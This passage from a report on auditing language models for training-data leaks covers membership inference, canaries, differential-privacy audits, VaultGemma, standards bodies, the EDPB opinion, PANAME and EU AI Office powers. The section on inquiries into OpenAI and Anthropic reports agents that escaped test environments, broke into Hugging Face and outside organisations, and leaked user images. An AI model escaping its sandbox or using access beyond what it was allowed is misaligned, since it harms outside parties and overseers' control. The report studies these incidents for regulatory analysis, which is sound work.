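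Loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A standard appointment letter has a low loss and a strangely worded one has a high loss, whether or not the model trained on them. Researchers have tried to correct for this, for example by dividing the loss by the size of the compressed text or by looking only at the least predictable tokens.

### Why early results misled

Several papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for tests of this kind. Many of them used Wikipedia articles from before a model's training as members and articles from after it as non-members. The two groups also differed in content, because newer articles mention newer people and events. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, describe how other researchers exposed this flaw by showing that a program that only counted words could separate the groups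 almost perfectly without consulting the model.

When researchers took both groups from the same dataset, most tests did little better than guessing. An audit needs a test that works on similar records, because the note in question probably resembles thousands of notes that the developer never collected. The comparison is therefore relevant, even though some critics object that it deliberately makes the groups as similar as possible. An auditor can check any comparison with little effort by running the word-counting program first. If the program can tell the groups apart, a good score on the membership test may reflect differences in wording rather than anything about the model.

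### Stronger tests on larger datasets

The poor results might have come from weak tests, so *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tried one of the strongest known methods, the likelihood ratio attack. The tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection of texts, so each text is in the training data of about half the models. This gives two sets of losses for each text, one from models trained on it and one from models that weren't. The tester checks which set the target model's loss fits better. Comparing losses on the same text corrects for how predictable it is, and splitting the collection at random prevents systematic differences in date between the texts a model trained on and those it didn't.

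The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web pages from C4, a public dataset. They used 128 reference models for each attack. When a model was trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The AUC didn't rise steadily with model size. It was highest for a model with 85 million parameters and among the lowest for the largest model.

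Training repeatedly on the same data had a larger effect. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. A company like the insurer might train for several passes over a small set of customers' questions, which could expose its data more than these single-pass results suggest.

For one model, 713 of the 1,000 texts that the attack flagged most confidently were training data. Guessing would have given about 500, because half of the collection was training data. If the share had been one text in 100, only about 2.4% of the texts flagged at the same threshold would have been training data. Many predictions for individual texts could also flip if the model were trained on the same data in a different order.

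None of the 713 texts was realistically extractable. An attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one. A membership test can therefore succeed on a text that nobody could realistically recover, so a low extraction rate doesn't show that membership is hidden.

Hayes and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit on how well weaker tests can do in the same setting. Their largest model is much smaller than current commercial ones, though, and the figures are hard to extrapolate because model size affects them unevenly.

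### Sorting real extractions from invented ones

Membership scores can also help judge whether text a model produced is copied from its training data or invented. Al Sahili and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model, the openings of 1,000 training passages and generated 20 continuations for each. They then used 11 scores to pick the continuation most likely to be genuine.

The elaborate scores barely improved accuracy. Choosing the continuation to which the model assigned the highest probability was right 50.8% of the time, and the best alternative was right 51.0% of the time. Nearly half of the chosen continuations were wrong, even though the benchmark's designers had picked fairly easy passages.

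A tester can also use a score to reject doubtful results. With a threshold that let through 5% of the wrong continuations, the best score accepted 40.9% of the correct ones, compared with 37.2% for plain probability. Out of 1,000 results, a tester using the best score would keep roughly 208 correct and 25 wrong ones, and discard about 300 correct ones. This could suit an auditor who needs a few convincing examples, but not one who wants to count every leak.

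In a larger version of the test, with 15,000 passages, the researchers also ran the word-counting check. It reached an AUC of 0.642 without using the model, compared with 0.875 for the best score. Wording alone could therefore explain part of the result, but not most of it.

### Auditing a dataset through a chat interface

Many commercial services don't return token probabilities, so an outsider can't compute the loss. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) present a test that needs only the model's next token. They designed it to detect contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the questions later used to measure its ability.

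Their test examines a whole dataset instead of one record. The auditor asks the model to predict a token in a document, then asks again after adding related documents from the same dataset to the prompt. The added documents usually improve predictions on unfamiliar text but tend to interfere with predictions on memorised text. In one example, they corrected 10 predictions and spoiled one in a patent that the model hadn't seen, but corrected two and spoiled 11 in a patent from its training data. The full test checks 16 tokens in each of 100 documents, so it takes at most 3,200 queries, two for each token.

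On 11 open models with known training data, the average AUC was 0.952, compared with 0.732 for a test that measured how much text the models reproduced word for word. However, the unseen datasets were all newer than the models, a weakness that had also produced misleading results in earlier work. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a difference in date can't easily explain why helpful material would make predictions worse. That supports their explanation, but it doesn't establish how often an auditor using the test would wrongly accuse a developer.

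The test was then inconclusive on all five commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued the text, but datasets they had probably seen scored about the same as new ones. A very capable model predicts much ordinary text correctly with or without help, so the test has few changes to count. The test also requires an interface that lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer, and some providers have withdrawn that option for newer models. The researchers conclude that black-box evidence alone can't prove that a developer used particular data.

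### Why proof needs a known false positive rate

To prove that a developer used the medical note, the patient has to show that the test would rarely flag the note if the developer hadn't used it. Training the same model many times without the note would show this directly, but is far too expensive. The patient could instead compare the note with control notes, as in an extraction test. But newer notes differ in date, and an outsider usually can't know whether the developer had the older ones. Without suitable control notes, the patient can't estimate the test's false positive rate, so a suspicious score doesn't prove that the developer used the note.

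*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) traces this objection to a 2024 paper by Jie Zhang and others, who also proposed a solution. Before publishing a text, its owner picks a code at random from, say, a million and puts it in the text. After the model is trained, the owner computes its loss for the published and unpublished codes. If the model never saw the text, the published code is no different from the rest, so it has exactly a 1% chance of ranking in the lowest 1%. The random draw fixes the false positive rate, whatever else the developer used for training. It also guarantees that the unpublished codes are comparable controls, which the patient could never be sure of having with real medical notes.

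A unique made-up record of this kind is called a training canary. The auditor looks for its effect on the model's predictions, so unlike a canary credential, it doesn't depend on a thief using it. But the owner has to plant it before the developer collects the data, so it can't settle disputes about existing texts. The developer's filters may also remove the canary if it looks like a meaningless string.

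Rossi and colleagues avoid planning ahead by using random strings that many datasets already contain, such as shortened web addresses and the long fingerprints that identify versions of code. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format and compare them with the real ones. In tests on open models with known training data, the method recognised datasets used in training without wrongly flagging any others. It suits collections of code and web discussions much better than medical notes, which rarely contain long random strings. The auditor also has to rule out that the model saw the same string on another page.

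### Measuring a canary's exposure

Exposure measures how strongly a model has memorised a canary. The auditor ranks the canary among all the values it could have had, with the one the model finds most probable in first place, and calculates

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

If the canary is a random six-digit number, there are a million candidates. If the real number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or 19.93. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 9.97, and if it ranks in the middle, its exposure is 1. A canary that was not in the training data has a probability of about 2⁻ˣ of reaching an exposure of *x* or more, so an exposure of at least 10 occurs by chance about once in 1,000 cases.

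The result depends on how the auditor sets up the test. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) inserted ten six-digit canaries into the training data 20 times each and reported the highest exposure. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and the highest of ten scores is more likely to be high by chance than a single score. Even if a model had seen none of the ten canaries, there would be a 65% chance that at least one ranked in the top tenth, with an exposure of at least 3.3. Auditors should therefore state how many canaries they used and how often each appeared.

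The choice of canary can matter even more. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Panda, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on data with different canaries. At a false positive rate of 1%, their test detected 4.2% of canaries that ended in a random token and 49.6% of those that ended in a new token added to the vocabulary. A developer who tests only random canaries could therefore greatly underestimate how much the model leaks. But no real medical note contains a token invented for an audit, so the higher figure describes a worst case rather than a typical patient's risk.

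Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for canaries that are both realistic and easy to detect. They had a language model write emails with its randomness turned up, which made the text unusual but often still readable. They added 3,000 of these emails to a 12-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and held back another 3,000 as controls. These canaries gave stronger results than the earlier designs the team tested.

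The same researchers tested a precaution companies sometimes take: releasing invented text written by a fine-tuned model instead of the model itself. They trained a second model on 100,000 invented emails and could still detect canaries from the original training data, although much less reliably than with the first model. Each canary appeared ten times in that experiment, and canaries made up 6.4% of the training data, so the leak was probably larger than for a note that appears once. Mitchell and colleagues caution that a low result is necessary but often not enough to call a model private.

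### What differential privacy promises

A canary shows what one test can detect. Differential privacy limits what any test could detect, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, *D* a dataset that includes the medical note, and *D′* the same dataset without it. The procedure is differentially private with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every set *S* of possible results,

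Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. In words, adding or removing the note can't make any outcome more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both 0, the note has no effect at all. An ε of 2 allows a factor of about 7.4, and an ε of 4 allows a factor of about 55.

Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each record can change the model's weights during training and adding random noise to the combined changes, so that nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular record contributed. More noise gives a smaller ε, but also makes it harder for the model to learn.

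### How an audit puts a lower limit on epsilon

The proof behind a private training method gives an upper limit on ε. A membership test can supply a lower limit. Let *S* be all the models on which the test flags the note. If the note was in the training data, the probability of a flag is the true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

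TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose a test detects 10% of canaries at a false positive rate of 1%, and δ is negligible. Then ε is at least ln(10), or about 2.3. If the developer had promised an ε of 1, the proof or, more probably, the code must contain an error.

That calculation treats the measured rates as exact. To allow for chance, *SnapAudit* (2025) uses the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate. With 1,000 inserted canaries and 1,000 controls, these rates would be about 8.5% and 1.7% at 95% confidence, and the lower limit on ε would fall from 2.3 to about 1.6.

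By the same formula, a guarantee with an ε of 4 still allows a test to detect up to 55% of the training records at a false positive rate of 1%. A claim of differential privacy therefore means very little unless the developer states ε.

### Why an audit measured 1 when the proof allowed 4

Panda and colleagues audited language models fine-tuned with a theoretical ε of 4. They created 1,000 canaries and added a random half to the training data. After training, they made 100 guesses about which ones had been included, using only the model's loss. In their best results, the audit showed that ε was at least about 1.3 with 95% confidence, or about 1 with 99% confidence. With ordinary random canaries, the average lower limit on ε was only 0.09 at 95% confidence.

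Part of the gap comes from the test itself, because even a perfect score could not have confirmed an ε of 4. Each canary had an even chance of being in the training data, so under differential privacy a guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), ignoring δ. Someone who gets all 100 guesses right can rule out, with 99% confidence, any ε for which this probability to the power of 100 is below 1%. That gives a lower limit on ε of about 3.05, or 2.99 once δ is included.

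Standard proofs also assume an attacker who sees the model after every training step, while Panda and colleagues used only the finished model, in which noise from later steps can hide the effect of earlier ones. *UniAud* (2025) compares earlier audits, mostly of image models. For a theoretical ε of 4, those with access only to the finished model reached about 1.3, and those with access to the training steps reached about 2.2.

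Using a single training run probably widened the gap further. An auditor who trains many models with and without a canary can measure its effect more precisely, but few can afford this for a large model. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes single-run audits as trading precision for efficiency.

Even the modest result depended on favourable conditions. In the main experiments, each canary appeared about 100 times in the training data. The audit's lower limit on ε fell to 0 when each canary appeared only once. It was also 0 when the model was trained to predict the whole canary, as in ordinary pre-training, instead of only its last token. A developer could truthfully report a measured ε of 0 after such a test, but that would show only that the test detected nothing.

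The true ε may be close to 1, because proofs are often cautious, or close to 4, because the test was weak, and an audit can't show which. Audits are more useful for catching mistakes, since a lower limit above the promised value would prove that the guarantee is false. Such mistakes are a real concern because private training is hard to implement correctly and hard to check in someone else's code. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, attributes this difficulty to existing training software, which often separates parts that must fit together tightly in a correct implementation.

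### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter open model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the formula above, a membership test with a false positive rate of 1% could detect no more than about 7.4% of the training data.

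VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 780 words, rather than people or documents. A short medical note that appears once would normally fit into one sequence. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's blog post *VaultGemma* that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that many sequences contain. The guarantee would therefore not keep a patient's illness secret if ten web pages discussed it.

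Copies weaken the protection too. Google counted repeated sequences separately, and a document could appear up to seven times in the training data, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. The ε values for separate copies add up, so two copies of a note have a combined ε of 4 and seven have a combined ε of 14. An ε of 14 allows a factor of more than a million, which is practically no guarantee.

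Google also ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages. It found no exact or close copies, while every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount. By the earlier calculation for tests that find no copies, fewer than about three in a million passages like these should be extractable this way. These results are good evidence that the training method reduced memorisation, but an extraction test doesn't measure ε, and Google's report doesn't include an audit that does.

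The privacy guarantee made VaultGemma much less capable. It answered 11.2% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model without the guarantee. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Google doesn't appear to have released a successor to VaultGemma. Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page lists newer work on private learning, most recently from October 2026, but no larger model of this kind. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026) still uses VaultGemma to study private pre-training.

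A company can also limit differential privacy to the fine-tuning of an existing model, which takes much less computation. The VaultGemma report warns that this can create a false sense of security, because it protects only the fine-tuning data. If the insurer fine-tuned an ordinary open model this way, the guarantee would cover its customers' questions but not any personal details in the model's original training data.

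### Who can run these tests

Most of the stronger tests need control over the training data or access during training. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025) introduces a new method that depends entirely on access during training. It measures how unusual each record's gradient is compared with the others in the same batch. A record whose gradient points in a distinct direction can leave more information about itself in the model. The method scores every training record without canaries and adds little overhead to training, but outsiders can't apply it to a finished model.

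| Test | What the tester needs | Who can usually run it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loss threshold | The record and the model's token probabilities | Anyone, for open models |
| Likelihood ratio attack | Similar training data, and the computing power to train many models | The developer |
| Planted random code | A text published before the developer collects its data, and token probabilities later | A data owner who planned ahead |
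| Random strings already in a dataset | The dataset and token probabilities | An outsider with a suitable dataset |
| Epsilon audit with inserted canaries | Control over part of the training data | The developer, or an auditor working with it |
| Gradient uniqueness | Access to the training run | The developer |

A regulator who starts an audit after training can't insert canaries and has to ask whether the developer did. If so, the regulator should ask for the inserted canaries, the controls, and evidence that the developer randomly chose which to insert, because a false positive rate calculated from hand-picked controls is unreliable. Without this material, an outsider can check little. For example, Google published VaultGemma's weights and described the method but did not release the training data, so nobody outside the company can repeat its extraction test on the same passages.

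The insurer is in a better position to test its own assistant because it controls the fine-tuning data. It can add a few hundred invented customer questions, hold back as many others at random, and compare the model's loss on the two groups after every round of training. Its customers can't do this and would have to rely on the insurer to publish the result.

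## What standards and regulators ask auditors to test

No official document gives regulators a complete test for checking the insurer's assistant for data leaks. Such a test would specify the definition of a leak, the procedure, the metric, the pass mark, the auditor's access and the report format. Several of the main standards, guides and legal texts specify some of these, but none specifies all six. The claim that no standardised method exists has also become weaker since 7 December 2026, when four French public bodies released a shared tool for testing whether models leak training data.

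### Standards and guides

Most technical standards are voluntary, although a contract or a law can make them binding. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in July 2024, lists data privacy among 12 risks. It recommends red-teaming, in which testers attack a system, to check whether a model outputs training text or is vulnerable to membership inference. It doesn't specify how many attempts testers should make or what leak rate is acceptable, so a developer could report following the recommendation after sending ten prompts or ten million.

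NIST's work on agents is newer. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked companies and researchers how to secure agents and measure their security, and in February it started an initiative to support agent standards. Neither step specified a test. CAISI's own experiments with adaptive attacks gave it good reason not to begin with a fixed list of attacks.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software flaws, comes closer to providing a test procedure. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second, and a list from December 2025 covers agents. These lists name problems without explaining how to test for them. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, published in November 2025, gives steps for separate tests of sensitive data leaks, training data exposure and membership inference.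 An auditor could use it on the insurer's assistant right away. But a second auditor could write different prompts and send more of them, and the guide sets no leak rate at which a system fails.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks that govern a company's use of AI. Outside auditors can certify a company against the standard. The certificate shows that the company has a process for finding and treating risks, but a certified insurer's assistant could still type customers' diagnoses into clinics' booking forms.

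On 14 October 2026, ISO/IEC (2026) published a more specific standard, ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems. It covers the consequences of these threats and ways to detect and mitigate them. ISO's abstract, quoted in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, describes the document as guidance and gives data poisoning and model theft as examples of threats. Guidance of this kind contains recommendations, so a company can't formally fail it.

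The companion document on privacy, ISO/IEC 27091, became a draft international standard in 2025. According to ISO, it helps organisations identify privacy risks throughout a system's life, evaluate their consequences and treat them. That could help the insurer organise its privacy work, but the document's scope doesn't mention a test for any particular leak.

In January 2026, the European telecommunications standards institute ETSI published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI. Under the standard, developers have to test a system's security before releasing it, and should check that its outputs don't let users reconstruct non-public training data. Developers can choose which tests to use.

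Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been writing standards to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally accepted for this purpose can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement, so a leak test in one of these standards would carry unusual weight. They have taken longer than planned. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, depending partly on when the standards are ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

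These standards might not apply to the insurer's assistant. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess risk or set prices for health insurance, but an assistant that only explains a policy could fall outside it.

The most complete test is AILuminate, which MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released in December 2024, but it measures harmful answers rather than data leaks. It sends a system about 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 categories of harm, uses other models to judge the answers, and gives one of five grades based on the share of bad ones. The top grade requires fewer than 0.1% of answers to be bad. AILuminate has a procedure, a metric, a pass mark and a report format, and it needs only black-box access.

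One of its categories is privacy, but the test checks whether a system gives a harmful answer about private matters, not whether it reproduces a real record from its training data or stores the prompts it receives. The number of prompts also limits what a grade can show about one category. If the prompts were evenly divided, about 1,000 would concern privacy. A perfect result on those would only put the failure rate below about 0.3%, by the earlier calculation for clean tests.

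### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data. If a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, the law does not apply to the model itself, so developers have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. Opinion 28/2024, which the European Data Protection Board adopted in December 2024, sets out how regulators should judge such claims (EDPB, 2024).

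The opinion sets two conditions, and a model has to meet both:

- The likelihood that somebody can extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, must be insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data from queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant.

Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. They decide case by case, mainly by reviewing the developer's documentation.

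Slides from the EDPB (2025) divide the evidence into four groups. The first covers design, including how the developer chose sources, reduced the personal data in them and limited what the model can output. The second covers internal or external audits, the third covers the model's resistance to attacks, and the fourth covers documentation, including the advice of the company's data protection officer.

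For the third group, the tests should cover "widely known, state-of-the-art attacks", according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's (2024) summary of the opinion. These include membership inference, regurgitation (the model repeats its training text), attribute inference (deducing a fact about someone in the training data), and two kinds of attack that try to rebuild the data from the model. A developer that ran only the standard extraction test would cover only part of this list.

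Because no figure defines "insignificant", two regulators could judge the same model differently. Suppose that somebody who knows the first half of a medical note can get the second half from the model in one query out of 1,000. One regulator might call that chance insignificant. Another could reasonably decide that repeated querying is a means "reasonably likely to be used", because by the formula for repeated attempts, 693 queries would give an even chance of success, and a simple program could send them in an afternoon.

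Lawyers quickly noticed the problem, and IAPP warned that national regulators might diverge because they don't always agree on what anonymisation means in general. It also argued that the EDPB opinion sets a high bar for both small and large developers and causes trouble for models that answer questions about public figures. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* made a similar point about interpretation and added that the tests are still being researched.

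The opinion also covers only personal data that a model retains from its training data. Other parts of the GDPR apply when a server copies prompts to another company, but they don't include a technical test for that either.

### The French PANAME project

PANAME, short for Privacy Auditing of AI Models, aims to turn the opinion into tests developers can run. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, started it in June 2025 with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN and a research project led by the institute Inria. The project is needed because, according to CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), developers who want a model to fall outside the GDPR very often have to demonstrate that it resists privacy attacks.

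In March 2026 the partners invited organisations to try out PANAME, a software library for extracting data from models or re-identifying people in that data (CNIL, *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)*, 2026). They published the first version on 7 December, according to Lausson's *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026). About 30 companies had volunteered to test it before the release.

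The library divides an audit into five steps, which Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME* lists:

1. Connect to the model.
2. Prepare the dataset for the test.
3. Run the attacks.
4. Calculate measures of risk.
5. Generate a report.

The attacks include membership inference, attribute inference and data reconstruction, and they can use black-box or white-box access. Ready-made connections exist for services with an OpenAI-style interface, for a file format often used to run open models locally, and for some classifiers. The insurer could therefore test an open model it had fine-tuned, and perhaps a commercial model it only rents. The test of the commercial model would usually be weaker because it would often lack token probabilities.

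PANAME has so far produced a tool rather than a set of findings about named models. Two auditors using it could still get different answers from the same attack on the insurer's model if one compared customers' questions with similar questions held back from training and the other compared them with newer questions about different policies. Early research on membership inference showed that the second comparison can produce a high score that has little to do with the model.

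The partners caution that a negative result can't rule out a leak. Data Governance Signal therefore recommends treating the results as one input to a risk assessment, not as proof of anonymity. A regulator's name on the tool could tempt companies to treat the results as proof. The partners plan a scientific challenge soon and a practical workshop in early 2027.

### The European Commission's powers since August 2026

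Unlike the CNIL, which can offer developers a test, the European Commission can demand access to a model to test it. The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots). On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can request documents, obtain access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale in the EU, have the model withdrawn, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

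*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the European Commission's "first tool of choice". The Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission unusually strong access rights. The Commission can request a model's source code and weights, and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access can extend to everything the company's own employees can reach. In principle, an evaluator could look for copied prompts on the servers and memorised text in the weights during the same audit. None of the outside researchers cited in earlier sections had access to both the servers and the weights at a major developer.

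The Commission may also require a company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the company could learn which prompts the evaluators use and train its next model on them. Independent experts can evaluate models on the Commission's behalf, after a check for shared ownership, staff or contracts with the company over at least the previous 12 months.

The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It governs access, experts and legal procedure, but leaves the test to be chosen for each evaluation. The Scientific Panel of 60 experts that the Commission appointed in June could help define the tests, because its remit includes evaluation methods (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

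These powers may not reach many of the leaks that customers worry about. The AI Act defines a "provider" as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market, so an inference provider that only runs other companies' open models may not count as one. The code of practice that many developers have signed also concentrates on four large-scale risks, which include cyberattacks and loss of control over a model but not data leaks. The AI Office, the regulator with the best access, therefore has other priorities and perhaps too few people. In a report cited by Lawfare, the organisation Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

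### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns agents that left their test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported.

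Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, announced in October that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions cover whether models run in environments they can't break out of. This matters for data leaks because an agent that can reach the internet during a test can send data out.

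On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

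It may not have the power to make such a finding. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and both incidents happened during testing. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," said Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports an unnamed Commission official's reply that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

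The Commission has taken a broader position elsewhere. It told Tech Policy Press that developers of advanced models must manage large-scale risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The two statements are consistent only if developers have duties during testing that the Commission won't enforce until something escapes.

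Legal opinion remains divided. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, believes the AI Office already has the powers it needs. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act regulates products and relies on concepts, such as placing a model on the market, that are hard to apply to a model that never reached the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that companies might not have to report similar incidents in future.

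The 53 user images that OpenAI's agents posted online came from its internal training and testing systems. On Scannell's reading, the AI Act would probably not cover that leak, although the users were real and the images left the company. The GDPR has no comparable exemption for testing AI models, so privacy regulators could still act, but without the AI Act's detailed rules on access to weights and servers.

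Reporting is also a weak point, because regulators can't act on leaks they don't know about. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Advisers on the Scientific Panel are concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

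### How the documents compare

| Document and status | Definition of a leak | Procedure | Metric | Pass mark | Auditor's access | Report format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST generative AI profile (published 2024) | Broad | Suggested actions | None | None | Not fixed | None |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide (published 2025) | One for each test | Steps for each test | Varies | No common one | Varies | Not fixed |
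| ISO/IEC 42001 (published 2023) | None | Company chooses | Company chooses | None for leaks | Company's records | Certificate |
| ISO/IEC 27090 (published October 2026) | Describes threats | Guidance | None in its scope | None in its scope | None in its scope | None in its scope |
| ISO/IEC 27091 (draft from 2025) | Describes privacy risks | Guidance | None in its scope | None in its scope | None in its scope | None in its scope |
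| ETSI EN 304 223 (published January 2026) | None | General duty to test | None | None | Not fixed | None |
| MLCommons AILuminate (released 2024) | Harmful answers only | Fixed | Share of bad answers | Five grades | Queries | Grades |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 (adopted 2024) | Personal data from training | List of attacks | Likelihood, with no formula | "Insignificant" | Not fixed | List of documents |
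| PANAME (first version, December 2026) | Personal data from training | Five steps | Included | None announced | Queries or weights | Included |
| EU Regulation 2026/1755 (in force August 2026) | None | Legal procedure only | None | None | Up to that of employees | None |

PANAME comes closest to a standardised test for training data. None of these documents has an equivalent for prompts that an inference provider stores or forwards, even though Dragos's canary credentials exposed thefts. The main public evidence for the canary method dates from November 2026, so standards bodies have presumably had less time to work on it.

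### Why a complete test is hard to write

People often mean different things by the same word. The EDPB's slides list "exfiltration" among attacks that get training data out of a model, while a network engineer would use the word for data that a program sends to an outside server, so a test for one would miss the other. Even with a single definition, some cases can be hard to classify, such as MiniMax's logging of web addresses.

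The systems also change. A certificate issued for Grok Build a week before xAI switched off the uploads would have been out of date within a week. The EU's access rules partly allow for this by letting the Commission reopen a closed case when a model's risks change significantly. A private certificate would need an expiry date, or a rule that certain changes cancel it.

Auditors' restricted access to models also makes a standard difficult to write. Requiring token probabilities would exclude many commercial services, which don't provide them, but an audit that relied only on queries would miss many leaks. A standard could define separate levels of audit for different levels of access, but companies would then have an incentive to advertise the easiest one.

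Attackers also adapt, which undermines fixed tests more than it undermines most product standards. A crash test remains useful because the hazards it simulates don't adapt to a car's design. But OpenAI's older prompt injection tests stopped being useful once its models passed nearly all of them.

### Whether to fix a test now

Customers are already choosing between systems they can't compare, which is a reason to agree on a common test soon. National regulators applying the EDPB's opinion could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A common test would also help small companies, like the insurer, that can't afford a research team to design their own.

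A standard adopted too early could have made a bad method official. A committee might reasonably have chosen one of the early membership inference tests whose high scores later proved misleading because they partly reflected the age of the documents. Auditors might then have used that test for years, and courts might have relied on it.

New attacks can also be hard to predict. Lausson recalls that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was once enough to make it output training data. A fixed list of attacks written before that discovery would probably not have included this one, so a model could have passed every test on the list and still leaked data.

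Hidden test prompts, like those in AILuminate, make it harder for developers to train for a test. They also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the test is any good, and they don't stop a real attacker from trying something new. A company that reaches a test's pass mark also has little reason to keep looking for leaks.

These objections apply mainly to standardizing the attacks and the pass mark, and much less to standardizing how auditors report their work. A standard could already require auditors to report the basic facts about an audit, the number of attempts, and how often the test flagged comparable records that were not in the model's training data. These requirements would still be useful after someone invented a better attack. PANAME could be a practical place to start, because its modular design should let the partners replace an attack without changing the rest of the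 audit.
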